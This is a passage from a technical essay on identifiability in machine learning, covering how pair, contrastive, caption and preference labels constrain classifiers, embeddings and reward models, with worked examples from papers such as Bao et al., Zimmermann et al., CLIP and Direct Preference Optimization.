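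The labeled images supply very little information compared with the training data. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten outputs to ten classes, so choosing one takes about 22 yes-or-no answers. If the network grouped the digits perfectly, one labeled image from each of nine classes would be enough, because the remaining output would have to match the remaining class. The matching doesn't change any weights, so an output that responds to handwritten threes did so before the matching. The labeled images show which output that is and link it to the word "three". If an output refers to whatever regularly activates it, then the matching only reveals a referent the output already had.

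The clusters line up closely with the digits that people recognize. Hsu and colleagues say that without the matching, the outputs "can be seen as arbitrary clusters", but only the numbering is arbitrary.

A better training method would not remove the need for the extra images. In *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023) rewrote the ordinary loss for class labels to use labels on groups of examples instead. The two losses are equal on average, and the ordinary one depends on the order of the classes. But the rewritten loss requires the probability that each example belongs to each class, which the method estimates from the classifier it is training. If the classifier's outputs are in the wrong order, the estimates will be too, so Wei and colleagues still use a validation set to match outputs to classes.

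Researchers usually also supply the number of classes, by setting the network's number of outputs. Hsu and colleagues also tried withholding this number, using 20 alphabets of 20 to 47 letters each. They took the pair labels from a second network that had learned to judge sameness on other alphabets. With the right number of outputs, the classifier got 83.3% of the letters right after its outputs were matched to letters. With 100 outputs for every alphabet, it got 80.2%. So the pair labels carry a good deal of information about the number of classes, even though they don't name any.

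### Two classes

Two classes can be reordered only by swapping them. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (Bao et al., 2022) derives an exact relation between a classifier's errors on pairs and its errors on single examples.

Suppose a classifier sorts animals into cats and dogs and gets a proportion r of them wrong. It predicts "same" for a pair if it puts both animals in one class. This prediction is wrong only when the classifier is wrong about exactly one of the two animals. If it is wrong about both, the mistakes cancel out, since two cats that it calls dogs still count as the same. When the animals in a pair are independent draws, the error rate on pairs is therefore

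R_pair = 2r(1 − r).

Swapping the names of the classes changes r to 1 − r and leaves R_pair as it was. Let R_clus be the smaller of r and 1 − r, which is the error rate on single animals under the better of the two namings. Solving the equation gives Bao and colleagues' first theorem:

R_clus = 1/2 − √(1 − 2R_pair)/2.

For example, if the classifier gets 18% of pairs wrong, then √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 and R_clus is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10. The classifier gets either 10% or 90% of the animals wrong, but we can't tell which from its error rate on pairs.

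Because R_clus falls whenever R_pair falls, a classifier that does better on pairs must draw a better boundary between the two classes. Bao and colleagues compared training on pairs with training on class labels across several benchmarks. On codrna, the error rate up to a swap of the two classes was 6.3% with 1,000 pairs, the same as with class labels. With 100 pairs it was 24.7%, against 11.0% with class labels. The theorem covers only two classes. For more than two, Bao and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for each class against all the others, but they have no proof that this works.

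### When one class is larger

Bao and colleagues' second theorem shows that pair labels can reveal whether a classifier has swapped the two classes, without any class labels, if the classes differ in size and we know which is larger. This works because members of the larger class are more likely to match a random partner.

Suppose 70% of the animals are cats. A cat's partner is another cat 70% of the time, so 70% of the pair labels involving a given cat are "same". For a given dog, the figure is 30%. The labels "cat" and "same" are both coded as +1, and "dog" and "different" as −1. Q(h) is the probability that classifier h's output for one animal differs from the label of a pair containing it, averaged over the two animals in the pair.

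A perfect classifier outputs +1 for a cat, which differs from the label when the partner is a dog. It outputs −1 for a dog, which differs from the label when the partner is also a dog. Either way, the output and label differ exactly when the partner is a dog, so Q(h) is 0.3. If the classifier has the names reversed, they differ exactly when the partner is a cat, so Q(h) is 0.7. A researcher who knows that cats are the larger class should therefore keep the names if Q(h) is below one half and swap them if it is above. If the classes are the same size, Q(h) is 0.5 for both namings. Bao and colleagues call the task "hopeless" in that case because the two classes are essentially symmetric.

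Bao and colleagues warn that naming the classifier's more common output "cat" can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose that out of every 100 animals, the classifier recognizes all 30 dogs but also labels 25 of the 70 cats as dogs. It labels 75 animals correctly, so its names are the right way round. But it outputs "dog" 55 times and "cat" only 45 times, so this method would lead the researcher to swap the names. Q(h) is 0.4 here, which correctly indicates that the researcher should keep the names.

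The number of pairs needed to name the classes correctly depends heavily on how unequal the classes are in size. For a classifier with a 10% error rate and a 70/30 split between the classes, Bao and colleagues' bound guarantees that 100 pairs are enough to name them correctly with a probability of over 99%. If the split is 51/49, the bound requires about 40,000 pairs for the same guarantee.

The training loss is symmetric even when the classes differ in size, because a classifier and its reversed version make the same errors on pairs. The difference in size only helps when someone combines the pair labels with outside knowledge. For example, a researcher who knows that there are more cats than dogs can use the labels to find the larger group and conclude that it contains the cats. The researcher doesn't need to look at any of the animals, but does need a description, "the larger class", that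 fits cats and not dogs.

### Whether the labels teach "same"

In all these methods, the network produces a class or class probabilities for each example, and a fixed rule built in by the designers compares them. A network could instead receive both items together, and would then have to learn from the labels what "same" means. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, proved that some learners cannot apply what they learn about sameness to symbols that were missing from the training data.

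Their example uses two-letter words. AA, GG, LL and MM are good, while AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people who see this list will say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appears in it.

Let D be the training data and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to word w after training on D. Let τ be a transformation that changes a Y in second place to a Z and a Z in second place to a Y, so that it turns YY into YZ. The theorem requires two conditions:

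- The transformation leaves the data unchanged: τ(D) = D. This holds because no training word contains a Y or a Z.
- The learner treats transformed words in transformed data as it treats the originals: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

Then L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so the learner must give YZ the same rating as YY and gets at least one of them wrong.

Whether a neural network meets the second condition depends on how the designers encode the letters. In a one-hot encoding, each letter is a list of 26 numbers with a 1 in that letter's position and 0 everywhere else. A word is two such lists in a row, or 52 numbers, and τ swaps the last two numbers. In an ordinary feedforward network, this has the same effect as swapping the weights attached to those two inputs. Both inputs were 0 throughout training, so the examples did not change either set of weights, and the random starting values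 came from the same distribution. A run is therefore as likely to rate YY above YZ as below it. This is why Brugiapaglia and colleagues state the result for trained networks in terms of the distribution of ratings over runs.

A person sees the same letter twice in YY, but a network with a one-hot encoding has separate inputs for Y in first and second place, and nothing in its data connects them. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) discusses a similar failure in networks that have to copy binary numbers, which cannot copy odd numbers if they have never seen a 1 in the last position. The paper also notes that a network's inputs and outputs are separate spaces even if they are the same size, so there need not be a single obvious way to match them. The network has to learn that the fifth input and the fifth output stand for the same digit, although its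 designer already knows this.

The result is weaker for other encodings. It still holds for common training methods if the letters' vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, because τ is then a reflection. But if the vectors describe the letters' shapes, so that Y is closer to V than Z is, no rotation or reflection can swap Y and Z while leaving V in place, and the proof for those training methods no longer applies. In experiments, Brugiapaglia and colleagues found that networks with one-hot encodings could not generalize to new letters, while networks with distributed encodings, which spread each letter over many numbers, partly could.

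Whether a classifier can apply a same-or-different rule to new letters also depends on the network's design. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) lists several ways to make this possible, including a copying operation, a special code for identical letters and shared weights. Brugiapaglia and colleagues argue that recurrent networks still fail even though they apply the same weights to both letters, but their theorem seems too broad as stated. A network that applies the same weights to both letters and outputs the squared distance between the two results meets the theorem's conditions, yet its output is always zero for YY and almost certainly nonzero for YZ.

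A face-matching network trained on same-or-different labels will always match a photograph with an exact copy of itself, even if the person in it is new to the network. This ability comes from the network's design, not the labels. To match two different photographs of a stranger, the encoder must detect features that her photographs share with each other but not with other people's. The labels can help it learn to do that only if those features also helped distinguish the people in the training data.

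## What contrastive training fixes in an embedding

A face-matching network gives each photograph a vector and has no separate output for each person. There are therefore no classes to reorder, but rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the loss. Under strong assumptions about where the photographs and pairs come from, unlimited training data would determine the vectors except for rotations and reflections. Real data often break those assumptions. The result also depends on how designers choose the pairs, because that choice determines which properties of a photograph the encoder learns to ignore.

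### The InfoNCE loss

InfoNCE is one of the most widely used contrastive losses. Each training step compares an anchor image x with a match x̃ and M non-matches x₁, …, x_M. The match is often a second version of the anchor that a program has cropped or recolored, and the non-matches are other images from the collection. Nobody has to label anything in that case, because "same" just means "made from the same image". The encoder f turns each image into a vector of length one, and the loss is

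L = −log [ e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + e^(f(x)·f(x₁)/τ) + … + e^(f(x)·f(x_M)/τ) ) ].

The dot product a·b multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For vectors of length one, it is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in dot products matters. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability the model would give the match if it had to pick it out of the whole group.

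Suppose the anchor's vector is (1, 0), the match's is (0.6, 0.8), and those of two non-matches are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot products with the anchor are 0.6, 0 and −0.6. If τ is 0.5, the exponentials are 3.32, 1 and 0.30, so the match's share of their sum is 3.32/4.62, or 0.72, and the loss is 0.33. Training changes the encoder's weights slightly to lower the loss, which tends to move the match toward the anchor and the non-matches away from it. It pushes the first non-match more than three times as strongly as the second, because the first is closer to the anchor. If the match moves to (0.8, 0.6) and nothing else changes, the loss falls to 0.23.

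The non-matches stop the encoder from giving every image the same vector. Identical vectors would bring the match as close to the anchor as possible, but all three candidates would get a probability of one third, and the loss would rise to 1.10.

The loss depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so rotating or reflecting all the vectors together doesn't change it. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product, 0 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6, is still 0.6. The non-matches also keep their dot products with the anchor, so the loss is still 0.33.

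But the anchor's first coordinate has changed from 1 to 0. If a researcher finds that the first coordinate of an embedding is high for photographs of people with beards, the loss gives her no reason to expect the same in another training run. There are also far more rotations than reorderings of classes. Specifying a rotation of the 960-number face embeddings in *How Far is Too Far?* takes 460,320 separate angles.

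### Recovering hidden factors

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that these rotations and reflections can be the only freedom left. Their theorem assumes that the data arise as follows:

- Each image x comes from a list of hidden factors z, such as an object's position and color. A generator g turns the factors into the image, so x = g(z), and different factors always produce different images.
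- The factors form a point on a sphere of radius one, and every point is equally likely.
- The match's factors z̃ are usually close to the anchor's. Their probability is proportional to e^(κ z·z̃), where κ controls how tightly matches cluster around the anchor.
- The non-matches are random images from the whole collection.

The encoder f never receives z or g. Even so, if it is flexible enough and reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited number of non-matches, then f(x) = Az up to a constant scale, where A is the same rotation or reflection for every image.

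The proof has three steps. First, as the number of non-matches grows, the loss approaches a measure of mismatch between two distributions, plus a term that does not depend on the encoder. One is the true distribution of the match's factors given the anchor's. The other is the distribution the encoder implies, in which probability is proportional to e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ). Second, the mismatch is smallest when the two distributions are equal, which requires f(x)·f(x̃)/τ = κ z·z̃ for every pair, so the encoder preserves every dot product between factors, up to scale. Third, only a rotation or reflection of a sphere preserves all the dot products.

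These assumptions could not support a stronger conclusion, because they have the same symmetry as the loss. If we rotated every point on the sphere of factors and changed the generator to undo the rotation before drawing the image, the images and pairs would stay the same. No method could therefore use them to tell the original factors from the rotated ones.

An encoder can recover individual factors only if matches differ from their anchors in a way that favors some directions over others. In another theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues let the factors fill a box or another convex region and make matches less likely the farther they are from the anchor, using a distance other than the ordinary one, such as the sum of the absolute changes in each factor. A change of (0.6, 0.8) and a change of (1, 0) have the same ordinary length, so a rotation can turn one into the other. But their sums are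 1.4 and 1, so that rotation would make a match look more likely than it is. A quarter turn takes (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6) and leaves the sum at 1.4, because it only swaps the factors and flips a sign. If the loss uses the same distance, the encoder recovers the factors up to permutations, sign flips and rescaling.

With this distance, a change in a single factor is more likely than an equally long change spread over several, so the pairs carry information about which directions are the factors. In *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2023) extended the result to four contrastive losses and to factors whose values are not equally common or that depend on one another. They note that recovering individual factors is provably impossible when the probability of a change depends on squared ordinary distance, as in a bell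 curve that is equally wide in every direction. Their theorems still require the designer to choose a distance that matches how the pairs actually differ, which Matthes and colleagues call a strong restriction.

### Ordering the coordinates by importance

*Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2023) removed the rotation without making assumptions about hidden factors. Its method, tri-factor contrastive learning, gives each coordinate a weight and multiplies each term of the dot product by it. If the weights are 2 and 1, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 1.2, but after a quarter turn their similarity is 0.6. A second part of the loss keeps the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in average size, which stops the encoder from canceling the weights by stretching its coordinates.

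Training adjusts the weights along with the encoder. If no two coordinates end up equally important, the best solution is unique except for the sign of each coordinate. The researchers settle the signs by choosing a reference image for each coordinate and flipping the coordinate's sign if it is wrong for that image. To check the theory, they calculated ten optimal solutions for a random 5,000-by-3,000 table of numbers that stood in for the data. The solutions were identical with the weights and differed by an average distance of about 102 without them. These were calculated optima, which trained networks rarely reach exactly.

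In Nelson and colleagues' terms, this is statistical identifiability, because it makes the coordinates consistent between training runs. That consistency doesn't imply that the first coordinate corresponds to any one property of the images. Its importance measures how much it lowers the loss, and a mixture of shape and color could lower the loss more than either alone.

### Tests with known factors

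Zimmermann and colleagues began with artificial data so that they would know the hidden factors and could test whether an encoder had recovered them. They drew ten factors at random, passed them through a network with random weights, and trained an encoder on the output. They then measured how much of the variation in the true factors a linear formula could predict from the embedding. The formula predicted 99.4% of the variation when the data met every assumption, and more than 98% in all their tests with other distributions of factors and matches.

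The encoder failed when the factors were more tightly clustered than the matches. If all the images are about as similar to the anchor as the anchor's match is, the loss cannot separate matches from non-matches.

Recovery of individual factors was less robust. To measure it, the researchers paired each coordinate with a factor and calculated their correlation. The average correlation was above 98% when the encoder's output space was a box, even if the loss assumed the wrong distance. A box has edges and corners, so most rotations of it do not fit inside the original. Without the box, the correlation fell to between 44% and 60% when either the true or the assumed distribution of matches was the same in every direction.

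They also created 3DIdent, a dataset of 250,000 computer-drawn images of a teapot. Ten factors determine each image: three for the teapot's position, three for its rotation, two for the colors of the teapot and the ground, and two for the position and color of a spotlight. The table shows the results for new images. "Normal" and "Laplace" are distributions of the changes between an anchor and its match, and Laplace favors changes in few factors at a time.

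| Source of the matches | Output space | All factors together (%) | Individual factors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal changes to the factors | Box | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Laplace changes to the factors | Box | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Normal changes to the factors | Unbounded | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Normal changes to the factors | Sphere | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5 | 46.3 |

Only the first row meets the assumptions of the theorem about recovering the factors together. The last row is closest to common practice, because most contrastive encoders output points on a sphere and learn from augmented images, such as crops and recolored copies. It is also the worst at recovering the factors together. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how augmentations change an image and the differences between matching images assumed in the loss.

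One experiment used data closer to real scenes, taking pedestrian outlines from driving videos and treating nearby frames as matches. With frames 0.05 seconds apart and an unbounded output space, the embedding's correlation with individual factors was 77% when the loss assumed Laplace changes and 58% when it assumed normal changes. The higher correlation under the Laplace assumption fits the theory, since earlier research had found that only a few factors change much between nearby frames.

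Nobody can score an encoder this way on ordinary photographs, because their true factors are unknown. Nelson and colleagues also point out that, without access to the true factors, nobody can check the theorem's assumption that matches spread out evenly in all directions around the anchor. Scoring was possible on 3DIdent because researchers had set the teapot's position themselves. Those scores show what an encoder can recover, but they can't be used to find out what it has recovered from photographs in general.

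### How the choice of pairs defines "same"

Some properties of an image stay the same under every augmentation. For example, flipping a photograph of a dog does not change the dog's breed. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the hidden factors behind an image into content c, which is always the same in both versions of the image, and style s, which may change and can depend on content. The paper's loss is lower when an encoder gives the two versions similar outputs and spreads its outputs out evenly. InfoNCE approaches this form as the number of non-matches grows.

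The best encoder provably outputs h(c), where c is the content factors and h is some invertible function. The proof assumes, among other things, that every style factor has some chance of changing and that the output has as many coordinates as there are content factors. An encoder whose output depended on style would give different outputs to two versions of some images, which raises the loss. An encoder that discarded part of the content could not spread its outputs as widely, which also raises the loss.

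The function h can be much more complicated than a rotation. Suppose the content consists of an object's size and its height above the ground. The encoder's two outputs might be size plus height and size minus height, or any smooth, reversible distortion of those two. Together, the outputs carry all the information about the content and none of the remaining information about style, but neither output has to correspond to size or height.

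"Content" here means only what the augmentations leave unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on images of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, and then tried to predict each factor from the embeddings. After training on small crops alone, they could predict the background color almost perfectly, but the object no better than chance. Small crops often miss the object, so the background was probably all that two crops of the same image reliably shared. When the researchers also changed the colors, they could identify the object from the embeddings almost every time but could recover almost nothing about the background color.

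In both cases the label was that two crops came from the same image. But for the first encoder "same" amounted to "same background color", and for the second it was closer to "same object". A researcher could not find this difference from the labels alone and would have to look at how the program made the pairs.

Face matching has a similar risk. Pairs that show the same person in different lighting teach the encoder to ignore lighting. If a photographer took all the pictures of each person in that person's own living room, the room would predict the labels as well as the face, and the loss would not favor the face. Adding pairs that show the same person in different rooms could fix this.

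Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested how well they could predict content and style from an embedding, using artificial data. They could predict almost all the variation in content, but only 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content. When style depended on content, they could predict 80% of it. By their theorem, the ideal encoder ignores style in both cases, so the higher score comes from content, which predicts style when the two are related. A probe that predicts an object's color from an embedding may therefore be using information about the object's shape, if objects of that shape are usually that color.

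### Where the guarantees fail

Augmentations that preserve content also break one of Zimmermann and colleagues' assumptions. On their sphere, a match can be anywhere, although distant matches are rare. If an augmentation never changes an object's shape, matches cannot occur in most of the sphere. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) introduced a "diversity condition" that rules this out. It requires that, for almost every anchor, the match has a nonzero probability of falling in any region of factors that has a nonzero probability overall.

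When some factors never change between matches, at least one distorted map of the factors provably gets a strictly lower loss than any rotation or reflection. Suppose an anchor has factors (0.6, 0.8, 0), its match has (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the first factor never changes. Their dot product is 0.36. Multiplying the second and third factors by 0.9 and rescaling each vector to length one raises the dot product to about 0.41, which brings the match closer to the anchor and lowers the loss. Shrinking these factors also makes the vectors less evenly spread, which raises the loss. But for a small amount of shrinkage, the decrease in loss is proportional to the amount and the increase only to its square, so the total loss falls.

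This theorem is consistent with the one about content and style. An encoder can lower its loss by playing down whatever changes between matched examples, and discarding it entirely would leave only the content. Whether this is a failure depends on what the encoder is for. Losing the lighting may be welcome in object recognition, but it will mislead anyone who wants distances between vectors to reflect distances between whole scenes.

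Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested this with three-coordinate factors on a sphere and five different generators. With diverse matches, a general-purpose network recovered the factors almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 out of 1. When they kept the first coordinate fixed between matches, the score fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the generators and to 0.72 for the fifth. They also tried a corrected loss, in which the non-matches share the anchor's fixed factors. This removes the advantage of distorted maps but doesn't rule them out. With this loss, the scores for four generators rose only to between 0.60 and 0.65, and the fifth scored 0.62.

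Encoders designed to reverse the particular generator did much better, scoring at least 0.88 with the ordinary loss, though no such encoder was available for one generator. The designers of these encoders knew how the data arose and supplied the information that the pairs lacked. The theorem describes which maps have the lowest loss with unlimited non-matches, but it doesn't predict which one a network will reach in training.

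Exact agreement between training runs is also unrealistic. Nelson and colleagues proved that when two runs of a network produce the same outputs, their internal layers differ by at most a constant times √(2L + L²) after the best rotation, reflection and shift. Here L measures how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If they preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and the internal layers match exactly after this alignment. But the bound grows quickly with L. The square root is about 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

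Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained image classifiers of the same design and found an average mismatch of 0.206 of the width of the space, after allowing for rotations, reflections and a change of scale. A method that looks for statistically independent directions in each network's activations removed some of the difference in rotation without matching any images between the two. None of the models in that comparison was trained contrastively. The results suggest that we should expect at most near agreement between contrastive encoders, but they do not measure how close that agreement is.

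### Pairing images with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. One encoder turns images into vectors and another does the same for captions. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs, which allow more than a billion image-caption combinations. The model has to pick out the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The loss is InfoNCE applied in both directions.

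Each label still only records whether two items belong together, but one of the items is text, so CLIP does not need a separate step to match its outputs to names. To classify an image, a user gives the text encoder the names of the possible classes and chooses the name whose vector is closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues found that this was as accurate on ImageNet as the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled images, although CLIP used none of them.

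Rotating the image vectors and caption vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, as before, but rotating only one set changes it. If an image has the vector (1, 0) and its caption has (0.6, 0.8), rotating the caption alone a quarter turn counterclockwise changes their dot product from 0.6 to −0.8. Training therefore fixes how the image vectors line up with the caption vectors, but not the directions of the axes.

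CLIP's text encoder receives a caption as a series of number codes from a vocabulary of 49,152 words and parts of words. The encoder starts with random weights, so the codes have no meaning for it beyond their use in the captions. If an engineer swapped the codes for "dog" and "cat" in every caption before training, along with the two codes' starting vectors, and left the images unchanged, every training step would go as it would have without the swap. The final loss and the image encoder would be the same, and the only difference would be that the code for "cat" produced the vector that the code for "dog" would have produced. This is an inference from CLIP's training procedure, not an experimental result.

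With new random starting vectors, the two models would differ, but each outcome would be as likely with one version of the captions as with the other, once the codes are exchanged. The same is true of any rearrangement of the vocabulary, as long as the engineer applies it to every caption. If she exchanged "dog" and "cat" in only half of them, each code would appear with both animals, and captions would be harder to match to images.

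Someone who types "dog" into the altered model will get pictures of cats. That is wrong in English, but it matches the training captions, in which the code for "dog" always accompanied cats. So training on pairs can connect a code to a kind of picture, but which code goes with which kind depends entirely on the captions, much as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German.

The exchange is also easy to detect, unlike one of Putnam's reinterpretations. The engineer can show the model a photograph of a dog and check which word is closest. Photographs of signs would provide another clue, because CLIP learns to read text in images and would have learned to match the letters "dog" on a sign with the code for "cat". If a model had learned only from text, with the two codes exchanged throughout, there would be no photographs to check. Someone who had lost the list of codes would have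 to work out which was which from how the codes occur together.

The photographs do not rule out Putnam's or Quine's reinterpretations, however, because those leave every pairing of image and caption unchanged.

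## What ranking labels fix in a score

Ranking labels can determine a learned representation much more fully than same-or-different labels, which don't settle the order of a classifier's classes or the axes of an embedding. If people choose as the model assumes, and their comparisons link all the answers, unlimited comparisons fix every score up to one constant added to all of them. But raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores have their own undetermined constant. And if people choose in some other way, the score can measure something its developers did not intend.

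### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores r(a) and r(b) of two answers into the probability that a person prefers a to b:

P(a over b) = e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. The table shows the predicted choices among three answers for three sets of scores.

| Scores of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
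|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 102, 101, 100 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 98% |

Comparisons can't distinguish the first row from the second, however many we collect. A score of 0 therefore has no special meaning, and an answer with a score of 2 is not twice as good as one with a score of 1. Doubling every score, as in the third row, makes the predicted choices more lopsided, so comparisons fix the size of the differences. A gap of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

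Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a slightly different model. In their model, each example's true value is f(x), which depends on its features x, plus a random amount. The random amounts follow a bell curve with the same spread σ for every example. The probability that the first of two examples has the higher value is then

P(1 over 2) = Φ((f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With unlimited comparisons, the estimate of f differs from the true f only by an added constant. A few examples with known values would be enough to supply the constant.

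The gaps a learner infers depend on the assumption of equal spread. Suppose the values in one pair of examples differ by 1, and those in another pair differ by 2 but vary twice as much. The higher-valued example wins equally often in both pairs, so a learner that assumes equal spread will give them the same gap. The spread σ also sets the scale, because doubling σ and every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' loss takes σ as fixed.

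The six standard datasets used to test the method include one of cars and their fuel economy in miles per gallon. A learner trained only on which of two cars had the higher figure had a typical error of about 3.2 miles per gallon after the best constant was added to its scores, compared with about 2.8 for a learner trained on the figures themselves. RankNet, an older method that uses the Bradley–Terry formula, had a typical error of about 8.1 with the same kind of learner. Because the test shifted scores but did not rescale them, some of RankNet's error may come from the wrong scale rather than the wrong order.

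### One constant for each prompt

Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two poems about rain at 3 and 1, and two explanations of vaccines at 2 and 0. Adding 50 to both poems' scores wouldn't change any predicted choice, because raters never choose between a poem and an explanation. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether the better poem should score higher than the better explanation. With a thousand prompts, they leave a thousand such constants undetermined, one for each prompt's scores. The same problem arises with any two groups of items that nobody compares with each other.

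Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They note that earlier developers often shifted the scores so that the average for every prompt was zero. That makes training more stable, but it gives an average answer to an easy prompt the same score as an average answer to a hard one. A reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, so its scores for poems and explanations may follow some pattern. But comparisons within prompts don't check that pattern, so a developer who discards every answer scoring below 0 is relying on something the labels did not teach.

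For training a chatbot, the constants don't matter. The usual aim is to produce answers with high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the chatbot before this stage of training. If π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, the best chatbot gives it with probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to x multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the same chatbot still maximizes the objective.

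Direct preference optimization uses this fact to train the chatbot without a separate reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer. But the term containing Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. That difference depends only on the probabilities that the chatbot and the reference model assign to the two answers.

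Suppose there are two answers, the reference model gives each half the time, β is 1, and people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Training leads the chatbot to give the first answer 80% of the time. The rewards implied by its probabilities are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. They differ by 1.39, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Rewards of 10.47 and 9.08 would fit equally well because they differ by the same amount. The method always uses the rewards for which Z(x) is 1, but this is a mathematical convention and gives no evidence about how good the answers are.

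### Why inconsistent choices reveal more

If people always chose the better answer, comparisons would reveal only the order. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C would lead to the same choices as scores of 10, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people would choose A over B 73% of the time with the first set of scores and 99.99% with the second. How often people contradict one another, or themselves, therefore shows how far apart the answers' scores are.

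In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much each kind of choice reveals about the rewards. They studied sequences of actions, such as a robot's path through a room, in which each step earns a reward and people compare the totals. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and cover all possible pieces of these sequences, they determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Even the additive constant is fixed, because the comparisons include a piece with no steps, whose total is zero by definition.

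Choices made without noise determine less about the rewards than noisy choices do. In every environment, multiplying the rewards by a positive number leaves the noiseless choices unchanged. In some environments, so does any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

The difference matters when the results of an action are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the gamble is better. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. Someone comparing the three outcomes would rank winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases.

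Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with people judging every pair many times. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the differences. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add that ordinary training data contain only the direction of each preference. If someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, the two choices don't show which preference is stronger. A reward model can learn about strength only by generalizing across comparisons.

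### How the model of choice changes the reward

Developers also have to assume what people are comparing. In the model that most research used, people compare the total reward earned within each of two short clips of behavior. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results,

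regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best behavior would earn from that point on.

Suppose an agent on a grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. It starts five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But V(end) is −3 in the first clip and −7 in the second, which gives regrets of 0 and 4. With these regrets, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

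If people do choose this way and a developer assumes that they compare total rewards, the fitted reward can match their strong preference for the first clip only if it is higher for steps toward the goal than for steps away from it. The learned number then measures progress toward the goal, although the reward behind the choices was a fixed penalty per step. This inference from the two formulas means that one set of choices can support two accounts of what the learned number represents.

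The total-reward model can also lead to the wrong behavior. Adding 2 to the reward of every step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the predicted choices don't change. But the reward for each step is now 1 instead of −1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, whose result allows comparisons between clips of different lengths. Adding 2 per step would give a two-step clip a higher total than an empty one, which would reverse the predicted choice between them.

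Knox and colleagues proved that if people choose based on regret, unlimited choices determine a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, whether or not the choices are noisy. They also collected choices from online workers, who compared clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies. However, the model assumes that people can recognize good behavior, which is less likely where they have little expertise.

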